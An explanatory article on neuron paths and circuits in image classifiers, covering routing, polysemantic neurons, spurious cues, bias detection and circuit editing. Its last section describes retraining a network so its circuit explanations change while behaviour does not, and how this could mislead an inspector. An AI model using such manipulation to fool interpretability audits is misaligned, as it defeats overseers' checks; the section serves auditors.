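In an ordinary ViT, every patch passes through all 3,072 neurons of every feed-forward block, and nothing forces the computation to separate. A router has to choose between experts, even when two suit a patch almost equally well. Each expert then learns only from the patches it receives, so a small early difference between experts can grow. The penalty for uneven use also pushes the router to spread patches across experts. These pressures make some division very likely, though not necessarily one by class. Cowsik and colleagues used no such penalty and still found specialised paths, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

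Experts are also far larger than neurons. Each expert in the small ViT that Han and colleagues used has 1,536 hidden neurons, so two zebra photographs could share an expert but depend on different neurons inside it. Han and colleagues also started all the experts in a layer as copies of the same trained block. If those experts changed little during training, images could take different routes but undergo nearly the same computation.

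Routed networks are also unusual among image models. *MoE-ViE* (2026), which introduces one, notes that earlier designs had not matched the best models without routing. Evidence from ordinary ViTs suggests a similar order, with colours and textures in early layers and classes in late ones. It is therefore plausible that routers exploit a division that would exist without them, but this doesn't establish that ordinary ViTs represent different classes with separate neurons.

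The network of Han and colleagues allows a fairly direct test, because they started it from an ordinary pretrained ViT and also trained that ViT on ImageNet without experts. One could check whether pairs of classes that share an expert in the routed version also share more neurons in the ordinary one than pairs with different experts do. The two sets of pairs should be equally close in WordNet, since similar classes probably share neurons in any case. If the pairs with a common expert shared more neurons, the router's division of classes would be one that ordinary training also produces. If they didn't, the division would more likely come from the routing.

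Routed networks could also be used to check the methods for finding neuron paths. When an image goes to expert 3, the neurons in the unselected experts have no effect on its label. If a path search picks one of those neurons, the result is wrong, and the error is easy to see, unlike in an ordinary ViT.

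## What class-specific routes would mean

If photographs of one class still favoured the same neurons after all the controls described so far, several quite different mechanisms could be responsible. Three ImageNet classes are enough to distinguish these mechanisms: the Pembroke corgi, the Cardigan corgi and the revolver. The two dogs look much alike, although a Cardigan has a long tail and most Pembrokes have a short one.

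### How early should classes differ?

ViT-B/16 has separate output weights for each of its 1,000 classes in the final linear map, so a neuron in layer 12 can raise the Pembroke score and lower the revolver score on the same photograph. A path search that scores each image for its own class will therefore almost certainly find differences between classes in the last layer, so finding them reveals little.

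Different classes do not strictly need different neurons, even there. A neuron with an activation of 2 for Pembrokes and 5 for Cardigans helps separate the breeds, though it is active for both. A path includes only the top-ranked neuron in each layer, so it could miss this difference.

A reliable difference in the first layer or two would be more surprising, because the network has had little chance to combine information from different patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches and isn't split between them. Features this local can hardly identify a corgi. If Pembroke and revolver paths differed consistently at this depth, the most likely cause would be the colours and textures of the photographs, such as lawns behind the dogs and plain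 surfaces behind the guns.

The same study compared the 100-feature circuits of pairs of images, layer by layer, and subtracted the overlap expected by chance. Pairs from the same class shared more features in later layers, while pairs from different classes shared few throughout. This fits other evidence that classes separate late. But the search for each circuit used the score of the image's own class, so same-class pairs had the same target, which could explain part of their increased overlap in later layers.

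### Four readings of a consistent path

A consistent Pembroke path could reflect a mechanism reserved for Pembrokes, a particular combination of features that many classes use, something else that the photographs have in common, or neurons that do little more than write to the Pembroke score. These readings predict different results in three tests:

| Reading | Neurons shared by the two breeds | Pembroke moved to a new background | Classes harmed by removing the neurons |
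|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanism | Few, even in middle layers | Same neurons | Pembrokes only |
| Shared features, combined differently | Many | Same neurons | Cardigans and other dogs too |
| Common attribute or background | Many, if both breeds appear on lawns | Different neurons | Any class that relies on grass |
| Writing to the class score | Few or many, in late layers | Same neurons | Mainly Pembrokes, and classes with similar output weights |

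If 1,000 classes each had a fully separate mechanism, ViT-B/16's 36,864 feed-forward neurons would allow about 37 per class, or three per layer. The circuits researchers have found are far larger, so they must overlap. Zhang's circuits for 100 classes each contained about 15% of the network, so the average component belonged to about 15 of them. The shared edges of the corgi circuits and the damage that removing neurons does to related classes also suggest overlap. A class could still have a small mechanism of its own in addition to shared ones, and Zhang's repair experiments make that fairly plausible.

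In the residual replacement study, the circuit for one photograph of a Granny Smith apple shows how a route can combine shared features in a new way. The most important features up to layer 5 (counting from 0) responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and became features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responded only to Granny Smiths first appeared in layer 9 and persisted to the end. The model could also use most of this route for limes, tennis balls or lawns. A Pembroke route might likewise combine features for upright ears, reddish fur and short legs, all of which other classes also use.

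This reading is easy to mistake for a separate mechanism, because both can produce a large W − B (the gap between agreement within a class and agreement between classes). Suppose a network has 20 general features and recognises each class by a different set of three, which allows 1,140 sets, enough for all of ImageNet. Two images of the same class would then share all three features, while images of two randomly chosen classes would share 0.45 on average. Class specificity would look very high even though each feature was used for about 150 classes. Telling the two readings apart requires counting how many classes use each neuron, as well as how many neurons each class uses.

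The third reading is that the neurons respond to something else the photographs have in common. In the residual replacement study, the circuit for a photograph of a freight car connected three earlier features, for containers, wheels and graffiti, to a late "freight car" feature. Containers and wheels are parts of the object, but graffiti just often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. So one circuit can contain both legitimate evidence and a misleading cue. Moving a corgi from a lawn to a beach would test for a background cue, but testing for a cue on the object itself, such as graffiti or a dog's collar, requires editing out that cue separately.

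The fourth reading is that the neurons mostly pass on a classification computed in earlier layers. Vilas and colleagues looked for neurons that could do this by comparing each class's output weights with the value vectors of every feed-forward neuron, without using any images. In deeper blocks, the best match for a class was much closer than in a network with random weights, so late layers contain neurons whose outputs point towards particular classes. If such a neuron is active on nearly every Pembroke image, it will appear in nearly every Pembroke path, but the network may have recognised the class several layers earlier.

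One could test for this by reading the class scores from the residual stream just before the neuron's layer. If "Pembroke" already ranks first there, the neuron is probably amplifying a decision made in earlier layers. One could also predict the late part of the path from the output weights alone. The more accurate the prediction, the less we can learn from the consistency about how the network recognises the dog.

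### Why "the zebra neuron" is an unsafe label

The name "zebra neuron" can mislead even when a neuron responds to nearly every zebra, because most of the images that activate it may show something else. Suppose a neuron is active on 49 of the 50 zebra photographs in the ImageNet validation set and on 2% of the other 49,950. That 2% is 999 photographs, so fewer than 5% of the images that activate the neuron show a zebra.

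Some of the other 999 images may have stripes, in which case "stripe neuron" would be a better name. But a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so no single name fits it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of ResNet-50. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

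A unit that responds to seemingly unrelated things is sometimes responding to a feature they share. *VisionLogic* (2025), which looks for visual concepts that affect a classifier's decisions, found that one unit of a ResNet responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. A second unit also responded to fox ears. The study found this many-to-many relation between units and concepts in a ViT too.

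One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using some neurons for several features. This causes little interference if the features rarely appear in the same photograph. Suppose neuron p responds to upright ears and revolver grips, q to upright ears and church roofs, and r to revolver grips and wheels. If p and q are active together, the photograph probably contains ears, and if p and r are active together, it probably contains a grip. Neuron p could rank first for both corgis and revolvers. A path comparison would count p as shared by the two classes, although it takes part in two unrelated computations.

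*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a way to measure how polysemantic a neuron is. The method takes the images that best represent the neuron, converts them into vectors that capture their meaning, and divides the vectors into two clusters. The further apart the directions of the two clusters, the higher the score. In the example, neuron p should get a high score because corgi ears and revolver grips have little to do with each other.

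Late neurons, which seem most tied to classes, may not be the easiest to name. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found that channels in the last stage of a convolutional network were more polysemantic than those in the stage before, with a median score above the earlier stage's 75th percentile. Whether this holds in ViTs is an open question, but the result is a reason not to assume that a late "Pembroke neuron" responds only to Pembrokes.

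A common response to the problem is to replace neurons with features found by a sparse autoencoder. In blind ratings for the residual replacement study, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found these features easier to interpret than neurons at every depth. Averaged over circuit sizes, circuits built from features accounted for 94.1% of the class score in the supervised ViT, compared with 61.4% for circuits built from neurons.

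That comparison probably makes neurons look worse than it would if it had used the hidden units in a neuron path. The "neurons" in that study seem to be the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. Leaving layer normalisation aside, one could rotate these coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that computes the same answers, so the individual coordinates have no special status. GELU acts on each hidden unit separately, which gives hidden units some individual meaning, although they can still be polysemantic.

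### Explaining by class or by concept

A method can start from a class and ask which units support it, or start from the active units and ask what they respond to. *NeurFlow* is a clear example of the first approach. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, build one tree of neuron groups for each class, working down from its output. For the Pembroke corgi, the method would proceed as follows:

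1. Take photographs that the network labels "Pembroke" and cut them into overlapping pieces of several sizes, about 2,500 in total.
2. Describe each neuron by the 50 pieces that activate it most.
3. For each neuron in the tree, find up to 16 neurons in the layer below that most affect its response to those pieces, using integrated gradients.
4. Sort each neuron's pieces into visually similar clusters, then group neurons that have similar clusters.

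A polysemantic neuron can join several groups, one for each of its meanings. To check whether a photograph contains a group's concept, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its maximum, then take the geometric mean of the results. Four neurons at 0.8 have a geometric mean of 0.8. If one falls to 0.01, the geometric mean falls to 0.27, while an ordinary average would still be 0.60. A concept therefore gets a high score only when all its neurons are active, much as p and q together indicate ears.

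However, the pieces in step 1 come only from photographs that the network assigned to one class. In the Pembroke tree, neuron p would seem to detect only ears, because those photographs contain no revolver grips, while in the revolver tree it would seem to detect grips. Explaining one class at a time can therefore hide the ambiguity that neuron groups are meant to resolve. Cao and colleagues also tested the method only on convolutional networks.

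*Granular Concept Circuits* takes the second approach. Its search does not use the class label and starts from neurons whose activation for the photograph is among the top 1% across the dataset. It then links a neuron to one in the next layer if the later neuron depends on the earlier one and both tend to respond most to the same images.

For one photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including separate ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Another search found a "wheel" circuit that tanks, minibuses and moving vans share. This kind of evidence supports the second reading, because a wheel helps identify all three vehicles. A similar search could check whether circuits for ears or fur recur across Pembrokes, Cardigans and other dogs.

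The method also analyzes the same hidden neurons as the neuron-path study. Silencing the circuits it found in ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5%, while silencing the same number of random neurons gave 77.2%. So the circuits matter as a group, but individual circuits may not. The sky circuit, for example, could be present in the scoreboard photograph without affecting the label. The rule about similar images may also make the network look more orderly than it is, since it can discard real connections that involve polysemantic neurons. The researchers also note that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

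Explanation by class is therefore better at showing what affects a label, while explanation by concept better reveals what different classes have in common. The residual replacement study combines some advantages of both, because it starts from a class score but uses features that people can often recognise. Its method seems the most promising of the three for distinguishing the four readings. However, its Granny Smith circuit describes a single photograph, so the search would have to be repeated over many photographs to learn what images of a class share.

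### What high and low consistency can mean

High consistency could mean either that a network has learned what a corgi is or that it relies on a shortcut, a cue that usually accompanies the class but does not define it. Suppose 90% of Pembroke corgi photographs include a lawn, but the dog's ears are clearly visible in only 60%. Suppose also that one neuron responds to lawns and another to ears, and that each ranks first in its layer whenever its cue is visible. For two random photographs, the lawn neuron will rank first in both 81% of the time and the ear neuron 36% of the time, so ranking neurons by consistency would put the lawn neuron above the ear neuron.

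A watermark would be an even more extreme case. If every Pembroke photograph came from one breeder and had the same logo in the corner, a network could recognise the class by the logo alone. Its paths for these photographs might be almost identical, but it would fail on Pembrokes without the logo.

Cao and colleagues found a real example in ResNet-50. An earlier analysis of image captions had suggested that the network associates flower petals with the class "bee". Their tree for that class contained one group of neurons for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for bees. Most images that the network wrongly labelled "bee" scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. Silencing these groups changed the predictions, while silencing random neurons had almost no effect. A consistency count on real bee photographs could not have exposed the problem, because most of them contain both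 bees and flowers.

Low consistency can also have harmless causes. A sleeping Pembroke seen from above and a running one seen from the side offer different evidence, and a robust classifier should be able to use either. Neurons in early layers may also vary for trivial reasons. For example, the corner feature described above can switch off when the image moves by a few pixels, even though nothing about the dog has changed.

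Interpreting a consistency score therefore requires photographs without the usual combination of cues, such as corgis indoors, lawns without dogs, and dogs in unusual poses. High consistency is reassuring if the path depends on the dog, but concerning if it depends on the lawn.

### Finding confusable and biased classes

The most direct practical use of neuron patterns is to find classes that a network tends to mix up. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, recorded how often each neuron was active for each class:

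P(neuron j | class i) = (images labelled i by the network that activate neuron j above 0.5) / (all images labelled i)

Each class then has a list of probabilities, one per neuron, and the distance Δ between two classes is the Euclidean distance between their lists. A small distance predicts that the network will confuse the two classes. The calculation uses the labels the network assigns, so it works on unlabelled photographs.

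To test the prediction, they examined the 1% of class pairs with the smallest distances and counted how many the network really confused unusually often. The comparison method measured distances between the output weights of the classes and needed no images:

| Dataset | Neuron probabilities | Output weights | Random pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO (several labels per image) | 100% | 84% | 3% |
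| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 45% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 21.5% | 31.9% | 1.3% |

Neuron probabilities predicted confusion between classes better than chance on all three datasets, but output weights did better on ImageNet, which weakens the case for using neuron paths there. Pembroke and Cardigan corgis may well have similar paths, but comparing their output weights might predict the confusion more reliably and with almost no computation. If labelled test images are available, one can simply count the errors.

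Tian and colleagues also looked for biased treatment of two classes a and b in relation to a third class c:

bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / (Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b))

In a network trained with labels for men and women, the measure flagged skiing, snowboarding and surfing, and the network mislabeled some women doing these sports as men. In the datasets with reported results for the 1% of pairs with the highest average bias, between 52% and 84% of those pairs had unusually unequal error rates.

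A high "bias" value does not always indicate unfairness. If the distance from Pembroke is 2 for Cardigan and 10 for revolver, the bias is 8/12, or 0.67. That is large, but Cardigans should be closer to Pembrokes than revolvers are. Similarly, one of the highest values on ImageNet arose because the network treated Eskimo dogs and rapeseed differently in relation to Siberian huskies. Interpreting the value requires someone to decide first which classes the network should treat equally.

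The method also cannot find problems within a class. Tian and colleagues give the example of brown and black cows that activate different neurons. Both are labelled "cow", so the class average hides any difference in how well the network recognises them. Finding such a difference requires subgroup labels or clustering the individual paths.

### Unusual inputs

Żukowska and colleagues suggest that circuits could help to detect outliers, but leave this for future work. For example, if a photograph labelled "Pembroke" takes a very different path from other Pembrokes, it may not show a Pembroke. A path that fits one class in early layers and another in late layers could also be a sign of tampering, as in the altered cat photograph that a network labelled "car wheel".

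Low within-class consistency would make such a detector unreliable, because many ordinary photographs would look unusual. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when outliers are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 is an outlier, and the detector flags 95% of outliers and 5% of normal photographs, fewer than 2% of flagged photographs will be outliers. A useful detector needs a false-alarm rate measured on varied, normal images, and it has to beat simpler signals such as a low probability for the top class. It also has to be fast, which rules out an exact path search, because that takes tens of thousands of forward passes per photograph.

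### Removing a class

If Pembroke images shared a route that no other class used, one could in principle remove the network's ability to recognize Pembrokes by deleting that route. Besides being used consistently, the neurons would have to be necessary for recognizing Pembrokes and unimportant for every other class. Experiments on related classes suggest that such neurons will often matter for other classes too. For example, deleting neurons for ears and short legs would probably also make the network worse at recognizing Cardigans.

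Making the network "forget" Pembrokes could mean stopping it from ever answering "Pembroke" or removing its information about them. The first only requires ignoring that output, which takes no knowledge of neurons. The second is much harder. Vilas and colleagues found that the share of images in which at least one patch pointed to the correct class in the last block was higher than the network's accuracy, so the last block still held information about the correct class for some misclassified images. Similarly, deleting neurons that write to the Pembroke score could remove the label but leave a representation of the dog intact. To test this properly, one would train a new classifier on the network's internal activity after the deletion and check whether that classifier can still recognise Pembrokes.

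### Correcting misleading cues

The evidence is strongest for using circuits to correct a network's reliance on particular cues. For seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, such as graffiti for freight cars, the residual replacement study built a circuit from one photograph per class, identified the cue's feature by eye, and switched it off.

The test compared real examples of each class with images that contained only the cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. It measured the probability that a real example gets the higher class score, averaged over the classes. Switching off one feature per class raised this probability from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses the whole training set for each class reached 0.917, so switching off one feature per class achieved about four-fifths of its improvement.

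But overall accuracy is a weak check for side effects. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is about 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs. If all 50 came from the seven treated classes, they would make up one in seven of those classes' photographs. Accuracy on each treated class, and on any other class that might use the same feature, would be a better check.

Żukowska and colleagues reduced OpenCLIP's reliance on a different cue, words added to a photograph. The model might label a corgi as a revolver if "revolver" is written across the picture. They used pairs of photographs that differed only in the text to search for the circuits that carry the effect of the added words. Weakening the signal along those circuits cut the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by only 1.2 percentage points. For words placed on a frame around the picture,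 accuracy fell by 7.2 points.

Both studies depended on a set of images that separated the cue from the object. A consistency score can suggest where to look, but it cannot separate the two. Single photographs can also help diagnose errors. When ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball, *Granular Concept Circuits* identified a circuit for soccer balls, and silencing it raised the score for the correct breed. That explains one error, but a repair would need testing on other schipperkes and on real soccer balls.

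### Circuits that change while behaviour does not

All these uses assume that a route found in a network is a reasonably stable part of how it works. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) tested whether someone could deliberately change a circuit without changing what the network does. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and repeated some experiments on ResNet-50. Each circuit described how the network computes the response of a single channel rather than a whole class.

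Nanfack and colleagues first retrained the network to change the images that people use to interpret its channels. This worked but left the circuits largely intact. They then targeted the circuits directly, which changed which earlier parts of the network ranked as most important for a channel, while the channel's own behaviour and the network's accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that circuit-based interpretations are not unique or stable. They also found that manipulating several circuits at once without losing accuracy was harder.

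Retraining may have moved the computation to other parts of the network, so that the new circuit correctly describes a changed mechanism. Or it may have changed only the importance scores, so that the method gave a wrong result. The new circuits reproduced their channels' responses about as well as the original ones had, which somewhat supports the first explanation. But a reduced network can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the full network's. A better test would be to remove the old circuit's parts from the retrained network and check whether the channel still works. If it does, the computation has moved; otherwise, the scores are misleading.

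Two networks with the same accuracy can have different apparent routes for the same job. Nobody seems to have tried this manipulation on neuron paths in ViTs, but there is no obvious reason it would fail there. An inspector who receives a network from a company with something to hide should therefore not accept a Pembroke circuit that appears not to use lawns as proof that the network ignores them. The inspector can test that claim directly, without relying on the circuit, by using photographs of corgis on other backgrounds and of lawns without corgis.
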